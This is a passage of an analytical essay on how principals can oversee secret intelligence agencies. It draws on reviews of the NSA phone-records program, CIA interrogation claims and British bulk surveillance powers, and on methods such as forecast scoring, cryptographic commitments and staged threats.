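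Some of these officials resemble the manager who prefers not to know. Former attorneys general told the committee that they would never have permitted the more unsavory operations if they had known about them, and the committee described a "reluctance to know" among those responsible for oversight. But one former attorney general had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another believed he could not have stopped it anyway, because J. Edgar Hoover, its long-serving director, was too powerful politically. The manager in Joseph and Poznansky's model can always shut a project down, so the model leaves out superiors who do not look because they are afraid to act on what they find.

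Nicholas Katzenbach, another former attorney general, explained that the attorney general was formally Hoover's superior and took responsibility for his work, which protected Hoover from public criticism. Hoover's popularity also protected him from the attorney general.

In 1971 activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took files that revealed the existence of COINTELPRO. The FBI ended the program that year under threat of further exposure. The Justice Department did not begin an investigation until 1974, and its investigators agreed to work from FBI summaries rather than the original files. GAO (1976) concluded that neither the Justice Department nor Congress had adequately controlled the FBI's domestic intelligence work.

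The Church Committee wanted to end the protection that ignorance gave senior officials, which would mean a higher x in Joseph and Poznansky's model. It held that presidents and attorneys general were ultimately responsible for what their agencies did, and should have known about it even if the agencies had deceived them.

Congress set up permanent intelligence committees after these investigations and tightened the rules again after Iran-Contra. Gibson observes that every major American intelligence scandal has led to calls for more oversight. Loch Johnson, the intelligence scholar, describes a cycle in which a scandal shocks legislators into intense scrutiny, which then fades. Zegart's figures offer some support. In 1987, the year of the Iran-Contra hearings, 73% of the Senate Intelligence Committee's members also held top leadership posts in the Senate. By 2007 this had fallen to 33%. But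 it had been only 35% in 1977, soon after the Church Committee finished its work, when the cycle would suggest a higher figure.

Oversight that depends on scandal is particularly bad at finding idleness, which leaves no shocking documents for burglars, leakers or journalists to find.

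## What independent reviewers found when they checked claims of success

Unless someone can check it against the files, an agency's claim of success is poor evidence if an agency that did nothing would make the same claim. Between 2014 and 2016, three sets of outside reviewers with lawful access to secret records checked some of the best-known claims of American and British agencies. An American oversight board found that a vast database of phone records had been almost useless. A Senate committee found that the CIA had credited harsh interrogation with successes that had other causes. In Britain, a lawyer who examined mass surveillance largely agreed with the agencies.

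### Fifty-four plots and a database of phone calls

In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was collecting records of nearly all the calls handled by certain American phone companies. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. An analyst could start from a number linked to terrorism, look up every number in contact with it, then the contacts of those numbers, and then their contacts. If each phone had been in contact with 100 others, the three steps would reach up to a million numbers.

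Officials defended this program together with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let agencies collect foreigners' emails and calls from American companies without individual warrants. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said the two programs had played a part in 54 cases, and politicians soon spoke of 54 foiled plots.

The figure of 54 looked less impressive once people examined the cases. By Alexander's own breakdown, 12 involved support for terrorists, such as sending money, rather than plots. Only 13 had a connection to the United States, and the phone records had contributed to 12 cases. His deputy, John Inglis, told senators there was perhaps one case that investigators could not have made without those records.

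The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) then examined the secret evidence. The Board is an independent agency within the executive branch, and its five members need Senate approval. They received classified briefings, watched the NSA demonstrate the database, and read secret court opinions and reports by inspectors general. To catch factual errors, they showed the agencies draft passages about the program's effectiveness, but not their conclusions. The Board's chairman described this process to Congress and said the agencies had cooperated fully (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*).

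To judge what would have happened without the program, the Board asked what information the phone records gave investigators that they didn't already have and couldn't have obtained in other ways. For example, the NSA's database gave the FBI a new phone number for a man involved in a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, but the FBI already knew about him.

Among the investigations of threats to the United States, the Board found none whose outcome the phone records had materially changed. It also knew of no case in which the program directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. The records helped show that some foreign plots had no American connection. They also provided extra leads about known suspects, but these largely duplicated the FBI's own work.

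The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that in seven years the NSA's phone records program had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. He was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver whom a jury convicted of sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction but ruled that the program had been illegal. It added that the classified record did not support any impression, created by officials' public statements, that the phone records had led to the evidence against him.

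The program did little good, but its staff meant well. The Board saw no sign that anyone had deliberately misused the records. Most of the NSA's breaches of the rules were unintentional and resulted from the program's size and complexity.

### The case for keeping it anyway

The Board's members voted three to two to end the program, a split along party lines, as Senator Chuck Grassley noted at a hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2015). The dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, had both worked in George W. Bush's Justice Department. They disagreed with the majority about the law and about how to measure the program's value.

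Brand argued that a preventive program could be worth keeping even if it had not yet been the key to stopping an attack, which is a fair point about rare events. If the records proved decisive once every 20 years on average, there would still be a 70% chance of seeing no decisive case in seven years. Cook thought the majority defined success too narrowly. Investigators who can quickly rule out an American connection can spend their time on more dangerous suspects, and confirming information from other sources is also useful.

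But the dissenters' argument about rare events could justify almost any program, because nobody can prove that a program will never be needed. The majority replied in effect that the government had to prove its case, since the program intruded on the privacy of nearly everyone in the country. The dissenters' argument is also weakened because the FBI could obtain many of the same records directly, so the database would add less even in an emergency.

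At the Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that the NSA might have been collecting only about 30% of calls. A complete database might have been more useful, but the government had told the courts that it needed comprehensive records and had apparently managed without them for years.

### Two new leads for $100 million

In 2015 Congress replaced the program with a narrower one. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to obtain those within two steps of a suspicious number. The NSA still received more than 434 million call records in 2018 while pursuing 11 targets.

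In 2020 PCLOB reported that the successor program had cost about $100 million over four years and contributed to 15 intelligence reports. Thirteen of these contained only information the FBI already had, so the program cost about $50 million for each of the two reports with new information. One led the FBI to look into a person and decide to do nothing more, and the other led it to open an investigation.

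The NSA had already shut the program down in early 2019. The year before, it had begun deleting the records it had collected since 2015, because phone companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive. The shutdown suggests that an agency can sometimes recognize that a secret program is not worth continuing. Even so, the Trump administration asked Congress in the summer of 2019 to renew the legal power permanently, in case it became useful later. Congress let it expire in 2020.

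### Successes credited to harsh interrogation

After the September 11 attacks, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on at least 39 of them. Interrogators waterboarded some prisoners, making them feel that they were drowning, and kept others awake for days. The CIA told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress that these techniques had produced intelligence it could not have obtained otherwise, and that this intelligence had stopped attacks and saved lives.

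The Senate Intelligence Committee began a full investigation in 2009, after journalists revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA cables, emails and other records. In December 2014, the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. The full study, at more than 6,700 pages, is still secret.

The staff chose the 20 successes that the CIA had cited most often or most prominently. They used the CIA's own records to work out what it had known and when. If the CIA had a piece of information before it used the techniques on a prisoner, the techniques could not have been necessary to obtain it.

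The CIA credited its interrogation techniques with the capture of Jose Padilla, an American whom officials accused of planning to set off a radioactive bomb. But the prisoner Abu Zubaydah had told FBI agents about Padilla in April 2002, and the FBI arrested Padilla in May. The CIA did not begin using its full set of techniques on Zubaydah until August.

The CIA also said that interrogating Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks, had helped to stop a plot to crash planes into buildings on the US West Coast. The committee found that the plot had fallen apart after one of its leaders was arrested in early 2002, before the CIA captured Mohammed in March 2003.

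The committee concluded that all 20 claims were wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases, the success had nothing to do with what prisoners said during or after the harsh interrogations. In the others, the information only confirmed what the CIA already knew, or the prisoner had provided it before those interrogations began.

The CIA replied that some of its claims had been inaccurate or imprecise, but it denied deliberately misleading anyone. It maintained that prisoners who had undergone the techniques had provided useful information. The two sides disagreed, for example, about the courier who eventually led the CIA to Osama bin Laden. The committee found that the best information about him came from other sources and from a prisoner who had not yet been harshly interrogated. The CIA pointed out that two other prisoners had lied about the courier after such interrogation, and that their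 lies had convinced analysts he was important.

However, the CIA no longer claimed to know that the techniques were the only way to get the information. John Brennan, its director, said it was "unknowable" whether the techniques had led to the useful information that followed. If so, the CIA had no basis for its earlier assurances that they were necessary. The CIA also agreed with the committee that it had never properly evaluated how effective the techniques were.

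Republican members of the committee objected that the staff had not interviewed the CIA officials involved. A Justice Department criminal investigation into some of the interrogations had made officials reluctant to talk, which was partly why the Republicans had withdrawn from the study. They also disputed some of the committee's timelines. They argued that harsh treatment had begun well before August, since Zubaydah had already gone without sleep for days when he told the FBI about Padilla.

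The Republicans and the CIA also accused the committee of using hindsight. A name may go unnoticed in thousands of reports until a prisoner reveals why it matters. Interviews could have helped establish when anyone understood a report, since the files may record only when it arrived.

This objection is strongest where the techniques only confirmed something in the files. It does not apply to a claim that an interrogation in 2003 stopped a plot that had collapsed in 2002. The study is therefore strong evidence that the CIA's public case for the techniques was unreliable, but weaker evidence that the techniques never produced anything useful, since it could not show what the same prisoners would have told other interrogators.

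The committee also struggled to keep its access to the evidence. Its staff worked on computers in a building that the CIA provided, and in 2010 CIA personnel removed more than 900 documents that they had made available. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the network.

### Sixty cases from British agencies

In 2016 the British government was asking Parliament for a new surveillance law, and the opposition wanted someone independent to check whether the agencies needed its most sweeping powers. The government gave the job to David Anderson, a barrister who was already the country's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. He examined four powers that can affect large numbers of people who are not suspected of anything:

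- Bulk interception allows the agencies to copy communications as they travel between countries.
- Bulk acquisition allows them to obtain records of calls and messages from communications companies, without the contents.
- Bulk personal datasets are collections of information, such as travel records, that mostly concern people of no interest to the agencies.
- Bulk equipment interference allows them to hack into many devices abroad.

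Anderson recruited a technical expert, a former police intelligence chief and a barrister with experience of challenging secret evidence. The team had security clearances and about three months for the review. The agencies gave them around 60 detailed case studies. The team also questioned about 85 intelligence officials and read internal documents, in which the agencies had less reason to exaggerate than in a case study prepared for a reviewer.

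For each power, the team asked whether the agencies could have achieved the same result another way. Anderson found that the alternatives were often slower, less effective, more dangerous or more intrusive. Without bulk data, for example, an agency might have to send an informant into a terrorist group or make many separate requests for phone records.

He found a proven operational case for bulk interception, bulk acquisition and bulk personal datasets, and a distinct but not yet proven case for bulk equipment interference, which the agencies had not yet used. The government had asked him only whether the powers were useful, so he did not judge whether their usefulness justified the intrusion on privacy.

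Nobody on the team dissented, but the civil liberties group Liberty criticized the review as rushed and said it had relied on former insiders. Liberty's most important complaint was that the agencies had supplied the case studies used as evidence. Suppose an agency uses a power 10,000 times and makes a difference with it 60 times. The agency could give a reviewer 60 impressive cases, although the power had been useful only 0.6% of the time.

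The internal documents and interviews reduce this worry but do not remove it. Sixty genuine cases would be enough to show that a power is sometimes useful, which is roughly what Anderson had to determine, but not how often it is useful or whether the agencies should spend less on it.

Parliament passed the law in November 2016. Two years later, the government said it expected to use bulk equipment interference much more than it had planned. This was the least proven of the four powers, and the public had no new review of whether it worked.

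### Why people trust secret information

Few people can read the evidence a cleared reviewer sees, so most have to decide how much to trust someone who has. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, the psychologists Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested whether people trust information more when they believe it was secret.

In one of three experiments, participants read two US government papers that took opposing positions on a foreign policy decision. The researchers told them that one paper, chosen at random, had been classified and that the other had always been public. Participants tended to think that the supposedly classified paper was better informed and better reasoned.

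In another experiment, all the participants read the same 1970s memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Those who thought it had been secret considered it more accurate and useful than did those who thought it had been public. They also judged the officials who relied on it to be wiser.

Such a bias has a sensible basis, since governments often classify their best information. But these participants could read the documents themselves, and the word "secret" still affected their opinion of them. The effect may differ for people who distrust the government, or when the secret concerns surveillance of the participants themselves. If the effect applies more widely, an agency might gain credibility by saying its evidence is classified, when it should lose some because nobody can check that evidence.

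### What made the claims possible to check

The reviewers in all three cases could read secret files, but they differed in where their examples came from and how they judged what would have happened otherwise.

| Claim | Source of the examples | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| US phone records helped stop terrorist plots | Cases the agencies had cited, with classified documents | Did the records add anything that changed an investigation? | No concrete difference in any case involving a threat to the US |
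| Harsh interrogation produced vital intelligence | The CIA's 20 most prominent past claims | Did the CIA already have the information? | All 20 claims wrong in fundamental respects |
| British agencies need bulk powers | About 60 cases the agencies supplied | Could another method have worked as well? | Proven case for three powers, unproven for one |

When an agency chooses the examples that reviewers check, a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. Suppose an agency could produce at least one case that reviewers found convincing for 95% of useful programs and 40% of useless ones. A reviewer who starts out thinking a program is as likely to be useful as useless should be about 70% sure it is useful if the agency produces such a case, but only about 8% sure if it doesn't. The findings against the phone records and the interrogation techniques are therefore stronger evidence than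 Anderson's findings in favor of the British powers, even if all the reviewers were equally careful.

The Board reached a different conclusion about Section 702. In July 2014, the same five members reported that surveillance under Section 702 had been the initial catalyst for identifying unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 of the cases they reviewed, and had supported an existing investigation in about 20 others. This makes it harder to dismiss their finding on the phone records as hostility to surveillance.

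Anderson's approval of bulk acquisition is harder to reconcile with the Board's findings, because this British power closely resembled the American phone program. The British agencies may have used their records better, or had more trouble getting the same information elsewhere. The reviewers also applied different standards. Anderson gave credit for speed and for avoiding more dangerous methods, while the Board's majority looked for evidence that the program had changed an outcome. The American program might have done better under Anderson's test, which is close to the one Cook proposed.

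Reviewers could check the claims partly because they were specific. The arrest of Jose Padilla has a date that can be checked, unlike a general claim to keep the country safe. The CIA had also made its claims before the committee began its work, so it could not replace them with better ones. In the phone records case, the reviewers could compare the NSA's contribution with what the FBI had found by other means, but few secret programs have a second agency doing similar work.

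All three reviews examined methods of gathering information, which leave dated records of who learned what. None tried to work out how many attacks an agency had prevented in total or whether its staff were working hard.

### One member left

The American board has lost most of its members since these reviews. In early 2025, President Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams, and the Board two short of a quorum. Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and a district court ruled in May 2025 that their removals were unlawful. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling while the government appealed. According to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025), it later put the appeal on hold because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a similar dispute. James (2026) was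 still arguing for the courts to protect the Board in November 2026, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

The Board's staff have continued to publish. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) appeared in April, shortly before the law was due to expire. It called Section 702 one of the country's most valuable tools for collecting foreign intelligence and concluded that the United States was safer with it. A full board had approved the project in December 2024, but no quorum voted on the finished report.

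Many of the staff's examples came from the agencies. In one, information collected under Section 702 helped foreign police arrest people planning to attack a concert in Europe. The public version does not explain what the police would have known without it. The staff also reported that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained information the NSA obtained under Section 702. This shows that the agencies rely heavily on this information, but not how much worse the briefings would have been without it.

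The staff also had classified briefings and documents, and a secret version of the report contains more detail. They were mainly studying changes since 2023, so they did not set out to repeat the Board's earlier assessments of the program's value. When the full Board examined the program in 2023, its members disagreed about reforms but agreed that the program made the country safer.

In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), civil liberties groups said that a one-member board was not independent. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the board's Section 702 report "a BethCLOB report". A spokesperson replied that the Board was following rules for working without a quorum that a full board adopted in October 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) more favorably described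 the findings as a strong case for renewing the law. The main loss is that no member with different views could question the agencies' examples or publish a dissent, as Brand and Cook did in 2014.

After earlier abuses led to stricter rules, FBI searches for Americans' information in the Section 702 databases fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. The Board's staff thought the rules were preventing unnecessary searches. But they also heard that FBI personnel were avoiding searches because of paperwork, tiring audits and fear of punishment for mistakes, and warned that the FBI might miss threats as a result. This is the trade-off between preventing abuse and preventing shirking, and it is hard to assess because nobody can count the threats missed when analysts don't search.

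Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection continued, so the lapse did not provide a rare test of what happens when an agency loses one of its main tools. The secret surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March, and the law allows it to continue until that approval expires. The Brennan Center, a research and advocacy group, calculates that the approval will expire on March 17, 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The court's ruling is still secret. By late November, its release was 72 days overdue and the privacy group EPIC had sued to obtain it (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*).

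Intelligence officials want Congress to restore Section 702. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described a plan to add it to the annual defense bill before the newly elected Congress takes office. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were among those pressing for a quick renewal. More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defense bill and wanted agencies to get a court order before searching for Americans' communications. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include Section 702. The Board last assessed the program with a quorum in 2023.

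## Judging an agency without seeing its results

A principal who cannot observe an agency's results must judge it in other ways, such as sending in cleared reviewers, opening the files years later, scoring the agency's forecasts, checking that officers followed the rules, or staging false threats and counting how many the agency catches. Most of these methods are better at finding abuse than idleness, and only staged threats come close to measuring how much protection the agency provides.

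### Cleared reviewers and inspectors general

The American and British reviews showed that outsiders with security clearances can test an agency's claims against its files. The risk to secrecy is small because only a few vetted people see the files. But the public sees only the verdict and has to decide whether to trust the reviewer instead of the agency.

Reviewers can be wrong because the agency controls what they see. According to an essay published by the London School of Economics (LSE 2014), the CIA gave the Senate committee more than six million pages on its interrogations but withheld more than 9,000 that the committee had specifically requested, about 0.15% of the total. If the CIA had withheld pages at random, the gap would hardly have mattered, but an agency with something to hide would withhold the pages that reveal it.

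Reviewers are more likely to find violations if they choose the files themselves. Suppose officers broke the rules in 2% of an agency's cases. A reviewer who reads 100 cases chosen at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one violation. If the agency chooses the 100 cases, the chance may be zero.

Reviewers also have to understand what they read, and the people who understand it best usually work for the agency or used to. In a 2014 article for the political science website Good Authority, Michael Colaresi recommended that the United States learn from Norway. Norway's parliament set up an expert oversight committee after an inquiry found a pattern of deception and abuse in the country's intelligence services. The committee has the highest clearances, reports to parliament and can release information to the public. But Helga Hernes, its former head, observes that such bodies rarely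 examine foreign policy and concentrate on surveillance of the country's own citizens. They are therefore unlikely to notice whether spies abroad get results.

An inspector general, who audits and investigates an agency from inside, has better access and more expertise. Colaresi wanted overseers who did not depend on the president. Gibson replied in Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014) that this proposal left out inspectors general, whose powers had grown. Gibson also repeated the warning that each new overseer gives the others a reason to leave the work to someone else.

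Lester (2015), in *When Should State Secrets Stay Secret?*, examined how American overseers fit together. According to a review published by the CIA, Lester considers the CIA's internal accountability stronger than its external accountability, because the executive branch has "continual control and perfect information". "Perfect" is too strong, since Allen Dulles controlled MKULTRA and arranged to know little about it. Superiors who would share the blame for an inspection's findings can also pressure the inspector general. Some inspectors do find against their own agency, as the CIA's did over the intrusion into the Senate committee's computers, but no overseer inside the executive branch uncovered the major abuses of the 1960s and 1970s.

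Lester also argues that stronger oversight has made American intelligence more secret, because the overseers combine to reinforce an internal security system. A legislator without clearance who suspects a scandal can only ask about it in public. Once a committee has clearance, the agency can answer in a closed room, and everyone who hears the answer has to keep it secret. The agency can then tell its critics that it has informed Congress. In the terms used earlier, internal secrecy can fall while external secrecy rises. The public benefits if the overseers use what they learn, but loses if they don't read the documents, as many members of the intelligence committees don't.

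### Opening the files later

Another approach is to let the government keep its secrets now and investigate them afterwards. Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, argued that this can make a democracy's foreign policy more effective. This approach requires a legislature with the power to investigate, freedom of information laws that cover national security, and a free press. The prospect of an investigation gives officials a reason to behave and voters a reason to trust them in the meantime. The loss of secrecy usually does little harm, because most secrets become less useful to an enemy over time.

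Colaresi collected data on these institutions and compared how democracies had fared in international disputes, using a Bradley–Terry model. Statisticians also use such models to rank sports teams. The model gives each side a strength and assumes that

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

A country with a strength of 3 would therefore win 60% of its disputes against a country with a strength of 2. Colaresi found that democracies with effective oversight were more likely to win, and inflicted more casualties on their enemies, than those without it.

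This is evidence against the fear that oversight cripples a country in a crisis. It is weaker evidence that oversight causes success, because countries that investigate their governments well may also have more capable governments, and a country with a poor intelligence service can still win a dispute. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018) also noted that no known work had yet shown that democracies with stronger retrospective oversight can actually keep more secret during a crisis.

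The main weakness of delayed disclosure is that the officials responsible may have left by the time the files open. The Senate committee took five years to publish even a summary of its interrogation study. Colaresi noted in the Good Authority essay that nobody had been punished, and that a future torturer in the agency could expect to stay anonymous and unpunished too.

A delayed penalty must also be larger to have the same effect. Suppose an immediate penalty of $1 million would deter an official who discounts the future at 5% a year. A penalty that arrives after 25 years must be about $3.4 million. If half of the officials have died or are otherwise beyond reach by then, it must be about $6.8 million.

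Disclosure can still hurt people who remain in power. Gibson notes that Colaresi's book *Democracy Declassified* cites Richard Nixon, who resigned over Watergate, and Ronald Reagan, whose approval rating fell after Iran-Contra. But both scandals broke while the presidents were still in office, much sooner than most archives open. Gibson would rather Congress examine secret actions when they happen. He quotes James Clapper, the former director of national intelligence, who said that if the government had been open about the phone records program from the start, "We wouldn't have had the problem we had".

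Officials who expect others to read their files can also put less in them or destroy them, as the CIA did with its interrogation videotapes. Even complete records show only what officers did and knew, not what would have happened without the officers' work.

### Scoring forecasts

Principals can check an agency's predictions without waiting decades. But *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) found that US intelligence had never systematically measured the accuracy of its estimates. It graded reports on qualities such as objectivity and timeliness, and investigated conspicuous mistakes. Some managers apparently judged analysts by how many reports they wrote.

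Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest using a measure such as the Brier score, which is the average over many forecasts of

(forecast probability − outcome)².

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

Suppose two analysts forecast the same ten events, three of which happen. Analyst A gives every event a 30% chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since three in ten events happened, but they don't help anyone tell which three would happen. Analyst A's Brier score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09)/10 = 0.21.

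Analyst B gives four of the events an 80% chance and the other six a 10% chance. Three of the four happen, and none of the six do. B's score is (3 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 6 × 0.01)/10 = 0.082. Analyst B is the better forecaster, but anyone who looked only at B's confident prediction of an event that did not happen would have preferred Analyst A.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think Congress often treats intelligence agencies this way. At hearings after the Arab uprisings of 2011, some lawmakers criticized the agencies for not foreseeing the events. The agencies could not cite their record on other events in the region, because they had not kept one.

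Analysts can expect the best Brier score, which is the lowest, if they report what they believe. An analyst who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Exaggerating to 90% or retreating to 50% would raise the expected score to 0.25.

Analysts also wouldn't have to put numbers in their reports. US intelligence estimates use seven standard phrases for probability, from "remote" to "almost certain", and a scorer can assign each phrase a number, such as about 65% for "likely". A small team could manage the scoring. One intelligence official objected that covering nearly 20 years of estimates would mean scoring at least 25,000 judgments, but that averages about five per working day over the period.

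A good score is easier to achieve on some subjects than on others. The best forecast of a coin toss has a Brier score of 0.25, while the best forecast of whether the top card in a shuffled deck is an ace averages about 0.07. An agency could therefore improve its average by forecasting more events that are nearly certain. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that independent raters could judge in advance how predictable each event is.

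An agency could publish the average score of its forecasts without revealing what it had forecast, so it would give up little secrecy. But the average would be another self-report unless a reviewer with security clearance had the complete list of forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

Scoring forecasts for accuracy works badly for self-negating prophecies, such as a warning that leads the enemy to call off an attack. If one analyst says the attack is 80% likely, another says 10%, and no attack happens, the first gets a Brier score of 0.64 and the second gets 0.01. Lower scores are better, so the second analyst is rated more accurate, although the first may have prevented the attack. Analysts could instead forecast what will happen if the government does nothing, but nobody can score that forecast if the government acts.

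Forecasts of rare disasters are also hard to score. If the true risk is 1% a year, an analyst who says 1% every year can expect a Brier score of 0.0099, and one who says a disaster is impossible can expect 0.0100. Friedman and Zeckhauser also describe a score based on the logarithm of the probability the analyst gave the actual outcome. This would give the second analyst an infinitely bad score, but only after a disaster had happened.

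Scoring applies only to predictions. It cannot measure the work of officers who recruit informants or break up plots, because their job is to change what happens.

### Checking conduct

In every kind of secret work, auditors can check whether officers follow rules, such as obtaining a warrant or recording a payment, without knowing whether the operation did any good. Such checks are a sensible way to limit abuse, which often consists of breaking a rule. They do much less to limit shirking, because an idle officer can obey every rule.

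Watching what agents do can make them worse at their jobs. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguished between observing an agent's actions and observing the consequences of those actions. Holmström had shown that extra information about an agent is useful when the principal can write a contract that depends on it. Prat considered agents who, like many officials, have no such contract but want to appear capable.

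Prat's main example is abstract, but it can describe an analyst who must either warn of an attack or give the all-clear. An enemy is preparing an attack half the time, and half of all analysts are able. Able analysts always recognize an attack, but when there is none, their evidence is no better than a coin toss. The other analysts' evidence is never better than a coin toss. Nobody, including the analysts themselves, knows which analysts are able.

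An analyst who follows the evidence is right five times in eight. Suppose the analyst's superior learns whether the advice was right but not what it was. The superior's estimate of the probability that the analyst is able rises from 50% to 60% if the advice was right and falls to 33% if it was wrong. The analyst therefore does best to follow the evidence.

Now suppose the superior also sees the advice. If analysts followed the evidence, the superior would estimate the chance that an analyst is able as follows:

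| Advice | The enemy was preparing an attack | There was no attack to warn of |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 67% | 50% |
| All-clear | 0% | 50% |

An analyst who warns never looks worse than one who gives the all-clear, and sometimes looks much better, so analysts who care only about their reputations will not follow the evidence. The best remaining outcome is that they all give the same advice every time. That advice is right only half the time, and the superior cannot tell from it which analysts are able.

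This problem gets worse when the superior rarely learns the consequences, as is common in secret work. Prat finds that only the fear of failure stops agents from conforming. In the example, a superior who always learns whether the advice was right can read up to 29% of it, chosen at random, before analysts begin to ignore their evidence. The limit falls to 15% if the superior learns this only half the time, and to 3% if the superior learns it a tenth of the time.

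Observing actions is not always harmful. If able analysts were right at least three-quarters of the time when there was no attack, all the analysts would follow their evidence even if the superior saw both the advice and the consequences, and the superior would learn more about who was able. The harm arises when one kind of advice makes an analyst look much more able than another kind does.

Some evidence for this theory comes from finance. Prat cites a study by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues, who found that American pension funds performed worse than mutual funds. Pension fund investors discuss strategy with the managers, while mutual fund investors mostly look at returns. But the funds differ in other ways that could explain the result.

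Prat's theory suggests that governments should keep advice confidential until its consequences become visible. More than 30 countries with open government rules allow some secrecy while officials are making a decision. The theory is harder to apply to a warning that prevents an attack, because the warning's main consequence may never become visible.

### Proving compliance without opening the files

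Checking an agency's conduct normally requires someone to read secret records. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that would let the public check some of these records without reading them. The system covers court orders that require technology companies to give investigators information about their users. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies, covering 57,392 accounts.

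Courts often seal these orders and forbid the companies to tell the people under investigation. The seals are supposed to be temporary, but Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget about many of them. Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each order, with facts such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal.

Frankle and colleagues replace the cover sheet with a public ledger to which people can add entries but whose existing entries they cannot change. The ledger contains cryptographic commitments. To make one, a computer combines a document with a long random number and turns them into a short code. Nobody can work out the document from the code. The document's author can later reveal the document and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the same code, so the author cannot substitute a different document.

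The system works as follows:

1. A judge approves an order and posts a commitment to it, along with the date when the seal expires.
2. The investigators send a request to the company and post a commitment to the request. They add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it can show that the email address in the request is the one in the judge's order, without revealing the address.
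3. The company checks the judge's signature and the investigators' commitment. It hands over the data and posts a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
4. Members of the public check the proofs. When the seal expires, they can ask the court for the order and check it against the original commitment.

The judges can also publish national totals without revealing their own figures. Each judge splits their figure into random-looking shares that add up to it, and sends one share to each of the 12 regional appeals courts. With only three courts, a judge who had issued seven orders might send 20, −35 and 22. The courts combine the shares from all the judges in a joint calculation that reveals only the total. In a simulation, 12 courts added up figures from 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds.

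The system is designed to expose people like a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 for forging judges' signatures to spy on a love interest. A forger could not produce a valid proof linking the request to a real order.

A cryptographic commitment to a court order hides the order's contents but still reveals that an order exists. In an area with little crime, a new commitment from the local judge might alert a gang to an investigation. Frankle and colleagues suggest that judges could sign as an unnamed member of a larger group of courts. Investigators could also prove that a request matches one of the past month's orders without revealing which one. For national security cases, Frankle and colleagues recommend commitments that would hide their contents even from an enemy with unlimited computing power.

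The proofs show that the posted records are consistent with one another, but not that every record was posted. If investigators send a company a request without posting a commitment, the company can report them to the judge. But if the investigators and the company conspire, they can post nothing, or post false records that agree. The system also relies on judges to post every order. The system would be harder to apply to a CIA officer who pays an informant abroad, because no judge or company would be there to post a matching record.

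Frankle and colleagues think the approach could work for the secret court that approves national security surveillance, which has complained that it cannot independently check whether agencies obey its orders. But perfect compliance would not show that the surveillance was useful. The NSA's phone records program was nearly useless, although its staff meant well.

Commitments could make some other methods more reliable, however. If an agency posted a commitment each time it made a forecast, it could not later change its forecasts or secretly drop the bad ones. A cleared reviewer could then open all the commitments and calculate the agency's score.

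### Planting false threats

The most direct way to learn how well an agency detects threats is to stage some. An inspector might have an actor try to buy bomb ingredients, or create a fake extremist persona online, and see whether the agency notices. Unlike with real threats, the principal knows how many staged threats there were, so it can calculate a detection rate without waiting for an attack.

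Suppose inspectors plant 50 threats and the agency detects 40, or 80%. Allowing for chance, its true detection rate for threats of this kind is probably between 67% and 89%. If the agency had detected all 50, the principal could be about 95% sure that it misses fewer than 6% of such threats.

Suppose a diligent agency detects 80% of these threats and an idle one detects 40%. By Bayes' rule, detecting 40 out of 50 multiplies the odds that the agency is diligent by

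(0.8/0.4)^40 × (0.2/0.6)^10,

which is about 19 million. Even eight detections in ten tests would multiply the odds by 28. In the earlier example, the principal needed about 295 quiet years to multiply them by 20.

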